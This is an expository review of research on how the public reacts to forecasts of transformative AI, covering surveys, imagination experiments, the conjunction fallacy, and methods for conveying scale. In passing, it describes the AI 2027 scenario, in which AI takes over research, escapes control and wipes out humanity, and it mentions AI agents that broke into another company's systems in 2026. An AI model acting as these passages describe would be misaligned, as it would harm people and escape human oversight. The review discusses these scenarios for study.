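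If, for illustration, *ρ* is 1% and *θ* is 1, then 2% growth with no extinction risk gives an interest rate of 3%. Raising growth to 30% gives a rate of 31%, while 2% growth with a 5% yearly extinction risk gives 8%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term rates were too low for markets to be expecting either kind of transformative AI soon.

The inference is uncertain because interest rates also depend on government borrowing and demand for safe investments. If savers expect to lose their jobs to AI while a few owners get rich, they may save more, which would lower rates even though investors expected an upheaval. A conclusion from 2023 also doesn't establish what investors believe after the events of 2026.

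Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion on AI in 2026, by Birnbaum's count in March. This spending shows that they expect AI to be profitable, but it doesn't require a belief in explosive growth, because a company can earn a good return on a data centre in an economy that grows by 2.5% a year. A bond trader who expected explosive growth could profit by betting on higher interest rates, and one who merely failed to feel the difference between 2% and 30% growth would miss a profit that other traders could make. If rates stay low anyway, disbelief is a more likely reason than insensitivity to scale. Most of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed also don't expect such growth.

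## Does telling people the change is near alter what they want?

Polls record what people already think about AI. To find out whether a forecast changes their views, researchers have to show it to some people and not others, then compare the two groups. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this with forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. If people are unconcerned about it because it seems far away, reading that it is two years off should make them more worried and more eager for the government to act.

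### Job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060

In March 2024 Menon and Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The year given was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group got no timeline. Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and rated how worried they were about losing their job. They also said whether they supported measures such as a universal basic income, limits on automation and more money for retraining.

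The abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) reports that the nearer dates generally did not raise concern about job loss or support for any of those three policies. Taken together, the three forecasts did raise concern about unemployment caused by technology but didn't change what people wanted the government to do. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that people who read a forecast barely changed their own estimates of when automation would arrive. Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing a job.

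It is safer to conclude from that last result that the nearer dates had no clear advantage than that distant dates frighten people more. If the four groups were about equal, each had some 610 people. On a yes-or-no question that splits opinion evenly, the difference between two such groups has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect of the 2026 date. The 2060 date's effect may have been statistically significant and the 2026 date's effect just short of it, without the two differing much.

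Menon and Zhang call Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". Reading a forecast made people slightly more concerned, so the word describes their policy views better than their concern.

### Did people believe the date?

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have worried people most because it was more credible than 2026. Suppose a 25-year-old in 2024 expects to work until she is 67. She gives the 2026 forecast a 10% chance of being right and the 2060 forecast a 60% chance. She would lose 40 years of work if automation came in 2026 and 6 years if it came in 2060. Her expected loss is therefore 4 years for the 2026 forecast and 3.6 for the 2060 forecast, so she could take full account of both dates and be about equally worried by them. But Menon and Zhang acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether credibility explains the answers.

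Scope insensitivity explains the result less well. All three groups read about the same change, so people who reacted alike to the three dates had not ignored its size. An earlier date arguably makes the personal loss larger, because it takes away more years of work, but scope insensitivity would still predict equal worry in all three groups and would not explain why 2060 stood out.

Normalcy bias is harder to rule out. A nurse can accept that machines will do her job in 2060 and still go to work tomorrow, but if she accepts the 2026 date she has to rethink her life now. If she rejects 2026 for that reason, she will still say that it isn't credible, so normalcy bias and real doubt about the date predict the same answers. Researchers could separate the two by varying the strength of the evidence they give people for the near date. Stronger evidence should increase worry more among people who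 are judging credibility than among people who are holding on to normal life.

Employment was still growing in 2026, so the people who dismissed the earliest date have been right so far. The survey is also a limited guide to the present, because it was run in March 2024, when most people knew generative AI as a chatbot and before Americans' expectations of harm rose between 2025 and 2026. A two-year forecast made now would name 2028, which people might find more believable than they found 2026 in 2024.

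### What nearness is supposed to do

Menon and Zhang based their experiment on construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed to explain how people think about things that are not here and now. According to the theory, people picture near events concretely and distant ones abstractly. Someone moving house next year thinks of a fresh start, but the night before the move they think of boxes and where the van will park. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* compares the abstract view to that of a bird flying over a forest, and the concrete view to that of a small creature on the ground.

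In this theory, an event can be distant because it is far off in time or space, happens to other people, or is unlikely. *Do True and False Intentions Differ in Level of Abstraction* describes experiments in which people thought about unlikely events more abstractly than likely ones. A reader who doesn't believe the 2026 forecast would see the predicted event as close in time but unlikely. The closeness should make the reader think about it more concretely and the unlikelihood more abstractly, and the theory doesn't establish which effect should be stronger.

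A date also gives people very little to picture. Menon and Zhang asked people about timing, worry and policy, so we can't tell from their results whether those who read "2026" imagined the change in more detail than those who read "2060". If they imagined it just as vaguely, the theory's mechanism was never triggered, and the flat result is not evidence against the theory.

The theory has a good deal of experimental support, but a popular related finding has failed to replicate. In 2008 Lawrence Williams and John Bargh reported that people who marked two dots close together on a grid later described themselves as closer to their family and friends. *Priming of Social Distance* repeated the experiments and did not find the effect, which casts doubt on the idea that a trivial cue can change how distant something feels. Whether people picture near events more concretely is a separate question.

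Climate campaigners have tried for years to make climate change feel close, reasoning that people neglect it because they think of it as happening later, elsewhere and to others. *Psychological distance and pro-environmental behavior*, a study of hikers affected by wildfires, reports little evidence that making the threat feel closer works on its own. Much of the apparent support for the approach comes from correlations. People who feel that climate change is close tend to act on it, but people who already care about the climate may notice more of its effects nearby.

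Researchers have also paid less attention to distance in likelihood, which seems to matter most for AI. *The Psychological Distance and Climate Change*, a systematic review from 2020, counted 12 studies of distance in time and 12 of distance in space, but only 7 of distance in likelihood. If Menon and Zhang are right about credibility, moving an AI forecast closer in time may make it seem less likely, and the climate studies offer little evidence about that tradeoff.

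### A number for the reader's own job

Information about a person's own occupation seems to have more effect than a date for the whole country. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh (2023) surveyed 4,284 American workers and jobseekers in spring 2022. They asked each person to estimate their chance of losing their job, or failing to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average estimate was 35%. Half the sample then saw a figure for their occupation next to their estimate, in red if the figure was higher and green if it was lower.

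The figures were the average guesses of workers in similar jobs in an earlier survey, rather than real forecasts. Golin and Rauh told some people that the number came from expert economists at Oxford and others that it came from people like themselves, but the label made no reliable difference.

People who learned their risk was higher than they had thought wanted more redistribution, and the more they had underestimated their risk, the more their support grew.

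| Response to bad news (Golin and Rauh) | Risk up to 50 points above own guess | Risk 50 to 100 points above own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Support for redistribution, in standard deviations | +0.12 | +0.34 |
| Preferred level of basic income | about +27% | about +116% |
| Intention to join or stay in a union, in percentage points | +2.8 | +9.3 |

If the typical surprises in the two columns were about 25 and 75 points, a threefold increase in the surprise roughly tripled support for redistribution and union intentions. That is far closer to proportional than anything in the bird study. But the estimates are imprecise, and Golin and Rauh did not randomly assign the larger surprise, because only people who started with a low guess could receive one. The surprise also concerned only how likely the loss was, since the loss itself was one job for everyone. So the experiment suggests that people can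 respond to the size of a probability when it is about them and appears beside their own guess, but it doesn't test their response to the size of a change.

People's plans for their own working lives hardly changed. Even very bad news did not make them more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. They turned to the government and unions instead, which makes sense if they doubted that retraining would help them.

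The evidence is mixed on whether personal information changes what people want more than general information does. Golin and Rauh cite an experiment by Clémence Ladreit in which figures for the whole economy changed people's view of the overall risk, but not their view of the risk to their own occupation or their policy views. But Zhang's earlier experiments changed people's factual beliefs without changing their policy preferences, even when the information was about their own job. Some of the disagreement may come from which policies people were asked about. When Aina Gallego and colleagues gave people in Spain information about the risks of technology, support for slowing the technology down rose, but support for compensating workers did not.

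### Trying the machine

Using AI makes the change feel closer than any forecast can. *Rage Against the Machine* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a July 2023 experiment in which 1,041 British adults of working age were given three office tasks. They had to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answer questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged about half of the participants to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

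People who had used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their job. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as beneficial to themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit AI. Yet they were more in favour of government-funded training and placed themselves further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues think these users expected to gain from AI themselves and were concerned about people who would not.

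All of the participants already had ChatGPT accounts, although 23% said they never used them, so ChatGPT was not entirely new to them. Still, the direction of the result counts against the hope that first-hand experience will make large forecasts feel real. A person who has just had help with an email has seen a useful tool, and on the view that people imagine the future from familiar parts, they will go on picturing a useful tool. Their response may also have been a fair judgement of what ChatGPT could do in 2023. The tasks showed people the technology as it was then, which gave them little idea of a society in which it had taken over most work.

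### Speeches and petitions

Politicians could change the tone of the message instead of the date. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of tone on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and early November 2024. Some read a statement by a fictional politician who promised new jobs and higher productivity from automation and AI. Others read one that warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, or one that gave both sides. A control group read nothing.

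With no attempt to persuade them, 64% of the control group said politicians should intervene and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The gloomy statement raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points, the balanced one raised it by 4, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. None of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own job.

Wanting politicians to intervene takes no effort, so the researchers also offered three real petitions on Change.org. The optimistic and balanced statements each reduced willingness to sign by about 3 percentage points, and the gloomy one had no significant effect. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3% did. Some people probably didn't sign because the link came at the end of the survey, but the drop is still a reason to be cautious about every experiment here that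 relies on stated support.

Any effect the statements had on policy views had also disappeared a couple of months later, when Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again. In between, the United States had held an election and the German government had fallen. The fading of one message's effect within weeks is weak evidence about whether hearing AI forecasts for years changes people's views.

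### Catastrophe in the headlines

Critics have long worried that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its present harms, five about its benefits, or none.

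The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests, and a larger follow-up experiment found no such drop. People thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. Campaigners have noticed the same tendency, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue for messages about nearby harms such as lost jobs.

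Another result from these experiments is more directly relevant to scope insensitivity, though Hoes and Gilardi were not looking for it. They asked people how likely each outcome was and, separately, how significant its impact would be if it happened. People rated the impacts of existential risks, present harms, and AI's benefits about the same. Disbelief can't easily explain this, because people were asked to assume that the outcome had occurred.

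Taken at face value, the result means that people who set likelihood aside still did not rate a catastrophe for humanity as much bigger than biased software. That is close to what the image account predicts. But on a ten-point scale, someone who gives misinformation an 8 can give extinction only 2 points more, however much worse they think it is. Some people may also have taken "significant" to mean significant for them. Asking how many times worse one outcome would be than another would remove the scale's upper limit, though people might find the question strange.

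### Changing the size and nothing else

None of these experiments tested scope insensitivity directly by varying the size of the predicted AI change while keeping its date and likelihood the same. We therefore can't say how much of the muted reaction to AI forecasts is due to scope insensitivity.

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such a test. It describes modest, substantial and extreme versions of the American economy up to 2030. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a point. Researchers could give each scenario to a different random group, with the same source and date, and ask people how worried they were and what they wanted done. Another group could read all three.

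Researchers would have to ask people to assume that the scenario comes true. Otherwise, people who doubted the extreme version could seem to be ignoring its size. If worry stayed the same as the scenarios grew larger, people would be neglecting size. If it rose only in the group that saw all three scenarios, people would mainly be lacking a scale to judge by. A slow but steady rise would suggest that each increase in size adds less worry than the one before.

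Researchers would also need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points on an evenly split question. That is more than twice as many as Menon and Zhang probably had. With smaller groups, a survey could miss a real response to the size of the change.

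## Does picturing a future make people judge it better?

A vivid scenario might improve a reader's judgement of the future, or it might only bias it towards the future the writer chose. If people underestimate AI because they can't picture the world it might create, describing that world could help. A reader who can't make sense of "30% growth" may follow a story in which a particular office closes in a particular month. But picturing an event also makes it seem more likely, even if it will never happen.

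### An election, a football season and cable television

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students to imagine the result of the 1976 American presidential election before it took place. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought he had a better chance than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for the previous year's champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups' forecasts of the team's record did not differ.

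Some students also had to explain how the imagined result had come about. This made no difference, which suggests that picturing the result changed their estimates, rather than having reasons for it. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) went door to door, telling some homeowners about the benefits of cable television, then a new service, and asking others to imagine enjoying the same benefits themselves. When the homeowners later had the chance to subscribe, 47.4% of those who had imagined the benefits did so, compared with 19.5% of those who had only heard about them. Imagining the service also made people want it more, but it did not change how popular they expected it to become. A scenario about one worker's life with AI might likewise change what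 readers want and do without changing their forecasts for everyone else.

Picturing a future event repeatedly can make it more believable, even if the person learns nothing new. In *Get Real*, Szpunar and Schacter (2013) had 30 students list people, places and objects they knew. The students then imagined a future event around each of several random combinations of these, such as a quarrel with one of their friends in a café they knew. When they rated the events, they had pictured half of them once and half four times.

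| Kind of event | Plausibility after picturing it once (1 to 5) | After picturing it four times |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 2.47 | 2.81 |
| Negative | 2.27 | 2.77 |
| Neutral | 2.66 | 2.79 |

The increase for neutral events was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Emotional events at first seemed less plausible than neutral ones, but repetition alone made them seem about as plausible. If this carries over to AI, someone who keeps returning to a frightening scenario may come to find it more plausible without seeing any new evidence for it.

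Imagining an outcome does not always make it seem more likely. In *The effects of episodic simulation on the cognitive and emotional expectancies*, Anderson, Clayton McClure and colleagues (2026) asked 187 students to list their personal goals and rate how likely they were to achieve them. One group then repeatedly imagined succeeding, but did not come to see success as more likely. This may be because people already have firm views about their own goals. Estimates about AI in 2035 may be easier to change, since few people have a firm view about it.

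None of these experiments found that imagining made people more accurate. Carter did win, so the students who had pictured his victory ended up nearer the truth, but only because they happened to be assigned to that group. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* describes an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic that came closer to testing accuracy. People imagined a scenario involving the virus, then estimated the risk of infection where they lived and learned the correct figure. Those who were surprised by the figure changed their estimates, and imagining the scenario first helped by strengthening what they learned from the figure.

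### When the picture won't come

Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about an invented illness that was supposedly spreading on their campus (*Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985). Some read that it caused tiredness, muscle aches and headaches, which most people have had. Others read that it caused a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. In each group, some students only read the description, while others tried to imagine having the illness.

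Students who imagined the familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch the disease than students who had only read about them. The result reversed for strange symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, and students who tried to imagine those thought they were less likely to catch the disease. They seem to have taken their difficulty in imagining the symptoms as a sign that they wouldn't get the disease, though that difficulty has no bearing on the actual risk.

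People will therefore tend to underrate what they can't picture and overrate what they have pictured, and both errors matter for AI. Someone who tries and fails to imagine an economy run mostly by machines may conclude that it won't come about. Telling people to imagine such a future could then make them more dismissive of it. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios*, a 2026 paper on why some climate futures lead to action and others do not, makes the related point that events that follow a familiar script are easier to imagine than unprecedented ones, and that people can understand a projection and still struggle to imagine it. The paper proposes a framework and doesn't measure the effect, but it is consistent with what happened to the students.

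A good scenario removes the difficulty of imagining a future by describing one. But readers may then give that future too much weight, because they can picture it more easily than the many alternatives.

### Why more detail sounds likelier

In July 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations.

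The second event can't be likelier than the first, since every future that contains both an invasion and a suspension also contains a suspension. In symbols, for any events A and B:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Yet the geometric mean of the forecasters' estimates was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together and 0.14% for the suspension alone. Judging a combination of events to be likelier than one of its parts is the conjunction fallacy. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations, so the longer version made a better story. Students made the same error about disasters when they put the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood at 3.1%.

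In both tests, different people judged the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning Poland may also have reminded the forecasters who read that version of a real danger that the others had overlooked. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *conjunction fallacy* adds that the gap doesn't show which estimate is wrong. People may have overestimated the likelihood of the detailed version or underestimated that of the bare one.

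That ambiguity matters for AI scenarios. Suppose readers of a detailed story give superintelligence by 2030 a 20% chance, and people who have heard only the bare claim give it 5%. The difference between the groups doesn't show whether the story misled its readers or showed them a route that the others failed to think of.

How people express the estimate matters too. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, reviews the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that many such errors disappear when people think in frequencies instead of probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman had found some support for this. When they asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of people wrongly gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% did so. Readers of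 a scenario could similarly ask how many of 100 possible futures would include everything in it, although they can't count futures the way they can count patients.

### Five likely steps

A scenario usually consists of steps, and each can be likely while the whole is not. Suppose a story has five, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

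0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A reader who sees five developments that each seem probable may feel that the ending is probable too, but the chance of reaching it this way is about one in three. Each added step makes the story more detailed and lowers the probability that all of it happens.

| Chance of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
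| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |

Sceptics can misuse this arithmetic. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%, but Trump won. A candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so the later chances should have been higher. The same can be true of AI, since a system that could automate programming would make other research more likely to be automated.

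The outcome may also come about by another route. Suppose it happens in half of the futures where the five-step story fails. Its total chance would then be about 66%, twice the chance of the story. Finding a weak step therefore lowers the chance of the story much more than the chance of the outcome.

### AI 2027

The best-known AI scenario is AI 2027, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. It describes the coming years in short dated episodes. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds AI that takes over the company's programming and then its research, while China tries to catch up, and superintelligence exists by the end of 2027. The reader can then choose an ending in which OpenBrain races on and AI wipes out humanity, or one in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

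The writers chose a scenario because hardly anyone had described a path to superintelligence in concrete detail, even though the heads of leading AI companies were saying it might be close. They wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises in which people played governments and companies. This is a sensible use of a scenario, because a writer who has to say what happens in a given month finds gaps that are easy to miss when writing only that "AI may transform society". Tversky and Kahneman thought that using scenarios to judge probability could be very misleading, but they accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible.

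The title added to the risk of misreading. The writers considered 2027 close to the most likely single year, but by the time they published, Kokotajlo thought the key developments were as likely as not to come in 2028 or later. Even the most likely year can have a low probability. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in 2027 and a 10% chance in each of the next eight years, 2027 is the best single guess but has an 80% chance of being wrong.

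Critics attacked the scenario's forecasts more than its storytelling. In June 2025, a physicist writing as titotal argued that the models behind the scenario's dates assumed accelerating progress with little support from the data. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the corrections and released a new model with later dates that December. Other critics feared that a story about an unavoidable race might encourage companies and governments to race.

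In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions for 2025. It estimated that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted and that most of the other predictions were on schedule. If that pace continued, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51, which would move superintelligence to the middle of 2029.

That is a respectable result for forecasts of a fast-moving field, though the forecasters graded their own predictions. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the scenario, because the predictions for 2025 were the nearest and needed the fewest earlier steps to come true. The steps on which the ending depends, such as AI taking over research and escaping control, come later. Readers who learn that the early predictions were roughly right may well feel more confident in the ending. Somewhat more confidence is justified, but the early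 results don't confirm it.

Vice-President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027, but the scenario's reach doesn't show that it improved readers' judgement. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign people to read either the scenario or a plain summary of its claims, then compare their forecasts with what happened.

### Two films about disaster

Researchers have studied how films about two other very large threats affected public opinion. One of these films, *The Day After*, shows a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri through the lives of ordinary families. About 100 million Americans watched it on television in November 1983, and politicians and campaigners expected it to change opinions on nuclear weapons. William Adams and his colleagues surveyed people before and after the broadcast and reported in *Before and After The Day After* (1986) that opinions had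 hardly changed.

The film may have changed so little because most viewers already believed that nuclear war would be terrible and had views on how to prevent it. Its picture of a ruined Kansas supported the case for disarmament and the case for a stronger deterrent equally well. AI is different because many people have no settled view that a film would have to change.

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) shows climate change bringing on an ice age within days. Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate, surveyed Americans after its release. Those who had seen the film were more worried about global warming than those who had not, though some of that difference may reflect who chose to see it. Only about a tenth of adults had seen it, and national opinion did not shift.

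Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) avoided part of that problem by questioning British filmgoers before and after they watched. Afterward, the viewers were more concerned about climate change, and many wanted to do something but didn't know what. Yet they also thought extreme events were less likely to result from it, a combination nobody would expect from the election experiments. The speed of the film's disaster probably explains it, since viewers who saw New York freeze almost overnight may have dismissed the whole idea as fiction.

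An AI scenario could have the same divided effect. The ending of AI 2027 may shake a reader and, by doing so, lead them to take the subject less seriously as a forecast. Researchers who measured only worry would count this as a success.

### The hold of *The Terminator*

Most people had a picture of dangerous AI long before they read a forecast. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer, Skynet, starts a nuclear war and sends armed machines with metal skeletons to hunt the survivors. The truck driver in the Los Angeles Times's report who mentioned the film to a pollster was drawing on very common images. In *Scary Robots*, a British survey published by Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal in 2019, a quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots.

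A ready picture of this kind can mislead people into judging a forecast by how much it resembles the 1984 film. Some will fear what the film shows and look for danger in machines with arms and legs, though the AI agents that broke into another company's systems in 2026 had no bodies. Others will notice that a warning resembles the film and dismiss it as science fiction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). He argued that people cite *The Terminator* as if it were a past case to learn from, though its events never happened and its writers chose them to hold an audience. Even people who reject the film's future tend to start from it and ask how reality will differ, which gives one invented possibility far more attention than is justified.

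He also pointed out that a forecaster can say "I don't know" or give a range, while a storyteller has to decide who built the machine, what it wanted and what happened next. This part of the objection also applies to AI 2027. Its writers tried to choose the most likely next event rather than the most exciting one, and they published their reasoning alongside the story, but they still had to pick a single event each time.

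### Several futures at once

Picturing several different scenarios keeps the benefit of picturing one and makes people less likely to assume that any one of them will happen. In 1995, Edward Hirt and Keith Markman published three experiments in which people explained either one or two possible outcomes of an event, then judged how likely the outcomes were. People who explained one outcome judged it more likely. Explaining two largely removed this bias, even when the second outcome was not the opposite of the first.

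Reading several scenarios also lets people check their estimates against each other. Suppose a reader gives slow, moderate and explosive growth a 50% chance each. Only one of the three can happen, so their chances can't add up to more than 100%, and the reader has to lower at least one. Someone who has read only the explosive scenario can call it 50% likely without noticing anything wrong.

The scenarios have to differ on the point in dispute. The two endings of AI 2027 differ on whether humanity survives, but they share the same events up to the branching point, so in both of them AI becomes vastly more capable within a few years. Comparing them may make a reader less certain about humanity's survival without raising any doubt about how fast AI will improve. The modest, substantial and extreme economies that Korinek and colleagues describe are better suited to the question of speed, because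 they vary how much changes by the same date.

Hirt and Markman also found that a second outcome helped only if people considered it plausible. An account of a slow future that looks just like today is unlikely to be as convincing as a detailed account of a fast one. The slow future needs its own events, such as a hospital that spends four years testing a diagnostic system, or a town that refuses planning permission for a data centre.

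## Which ways of explaining very large change help

A story can make a future easy to picture, but readers still have to judge how large the change is. Other methods are meant to convey size directly. Most come from research on news, charity, health or the climate, and hardly anyone has tried them on forecasts about AI.

Researchers have also measured success in different ways. Some tested whether people understood a quantity better, for example by asking them to spot an error in it. Others tested whether people gave more money, backed a policy or said they would act. Either result can occur without the other. A father who signs a petition about chatbots and children may still think AI is about as big a change as the smartphone, and an economist who understands what 30% growth means may not want anything done about it.

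### One firearm for every American

Americans own almost 300 million firearms, a number few people know how to interpret. According to Microsoft, whose researchers tested the example, it helps to add that this is about one firearm for every person in the country. *Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News* (Barrio, Goldstein and Hofman, 2016) calls such an addition a perspective, which restates an unfamiliar number as a ratio, a rank or a different unit.

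"Improving Comprehension of Numbers in the News" reports three randomised experiments, with more than 3,200 participants, on "perspectives", which are short sentences that put a number in context. People wrote the perspectives for numbers in online news articles. Perspectives substantially improved participants' ability to remember figures they had read, to estimate figures they hadn't, and to notice when someone had altered one. Noticing errors matters most for AI forecasts, because a listener who wouldn't notice if a newsreader said 3% growth instead of 30% hasn't understood how large the claim is.

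A comparison can help without being exact. *To Put That in Perspective* (Riederer, Hofman and Goldstein, 2018) used experiments with over 1,000 people to test what makes a comparison helpful, and found benefits that lasted six weeks. Americans understood Pakistan's area better when it was described as twice California's than as five times Georgia's, although the second comparison is more accurate. They knew California better, and two is an easier number to use. *Putting scientific results in perspective* (Kim, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) found that analogies to familiar differences, such as the difference in height between people of two ages, could convey the size of an effect as well as precise statistics.

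The easiest rule is to divide the number by the population. Cao, Spatharioti and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing scalable strategies for generating numerical perspectives*, compared this rule with suggestions from online workers and with a program that searched Wikipedia for something relevant to the article. For a cut of $100 million in the US military budget, the rule gave 30 cents per American, the workers gave the price of a private jet, and the program gave 0.01% of that budget. Participants acting as news editors liked the per-person figures and the program's suggestions about equally, and preferred both to the workers' suggestions. Their preferences are weaker evidence than a test of whether readers understood the wording.

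Restating a number can also change what people want. *How common depictions of wealth distributions can bias people to underestimate inequality* gives two descriptions of the same facts. In one, the richest tenth of Americans hold about three times as much wealth as everyone else put together. In the other, the average person in that tenth holds 27 times as much as the average person outside it. For example, if ten people share $300 and the other ninety share $100, each of the ten has $30 and each of the ninety has about $1.11. The paper found that people who saw the per-person version supported redistribution more. This may be because they understood inequality better, but whoever chooses the comparison still influences the reaction.

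None of these experiments used a forecast of economic growth. An obvious unit for one would be a year of ordinary growth, which most adults have lived through many times. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, an economy growing at rate *g* gets through

ln(1 + *g*) / ln(1.02)

ordinary years of growth in each calendar year. At the median economist's 2.5%, a year brings about fifteen months of ordinary growth. At 30%, it brings more than thirteen years' worth. A listener who can't judge either percentage may still see that these two forecasts describe different worlds.

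### One child, then twenty

Unit asking is meant to make people take the number of cases into account by having them value a single case first. Christopher Hsee and colleagues introduced the method in *Unit Asking* (2013). In one of their studies, a kindergarten principal wanted Christmas presents for twenty poor children. People who were asked about one child offered about $15, and a separate group who were asked about all twenty offered about $18. When the same person named an amount for one child and then for all twenty, the second amount was much higher, presumably because it seems wrong to value twenty children at hardly more than one.

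Unit asking also worked in real fund-raising. The Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause* describes a study in which 101 wealthy business students could support the research of 70 doctoral students. The method raised donations by over 500%.

Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the kindergarten study twice and found smaller effects, 0.24 and 0.48 standard deviations compared with 0.88 in the original. The 0.24 result could have been due to chance. Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues (2020), in *Unit Asking*, found that the method raised donations for animals and the environment as well as for children. In the first study by Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024), in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, 984 Americans considered the same twenty children and offered an average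 of $90 with unit asking and $47 without it.

Donors who give more for twenty children may not be taking account of the number, since they might have offered the same $90 for two hundred. *Investigating (sequential) unit asking* (2023) tested this in four studies with 2,045 people and found no evidence that offers rose with the size of the group. Unit asking gave donations a single boost, whatever the number. A fifth study replaced the donation question with a willingness-to-pay survey, and there people did respond to size, whether or not they had valued one case first. Moche and colleagues, however, conclude from their five studies that unit asking does make people more sensitive to numbers. The method reliably raises more money, but it is much less certain to improve anyone's sense of scale.

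Nobody seems to have tried unit asking on AI. It would suit consequences that people can count, such as lost jobs. A voter might first say how much help one laid-off worker should get, perhaps $5,000 for retraining. The rapid-progress scenario in Karger's survey implied that AI would eliminate around 10 million American jobs by 2050, so giving each of those workers the same help would cost $50 billion. The voter could then decide whether to keep the first answer. This wouldn't work for a change in who holds power, because it has no single unit to start from.

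### Whether the lake froze

Slow change is hard to notice partly because each year looks much like the last. Grace Liu and colleagues tested a way around this in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025). Participants read about a town where people skated on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of winter temperatures, which rose gradually. Others saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The second group thought climate change had affected the town more, and the result was the same with records from real lakes.

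Gradual warming can produce a change that people easily notice. Suppose a lake freezes whenever the average winter temperature is below zero. Winters start at an average of −2°C, vary from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 degrees, and warm by 3 degrees over sixty years. The lake freezes in about 95% of winters at the start and 20% at the end. The yearly warming of 0.05 degrees is too small to notice amid the ordinary variation, but a grandmother who skated there every winter as a girl will notice that her grandchildren rarely can.

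Liu and colleagues think the display works because people see a sudden shift in it. The underlying temperature had no such shift, so the stronger reaction rests partly on an illusion. But the temperature graph left out whether residents could skate, which mattered to them.

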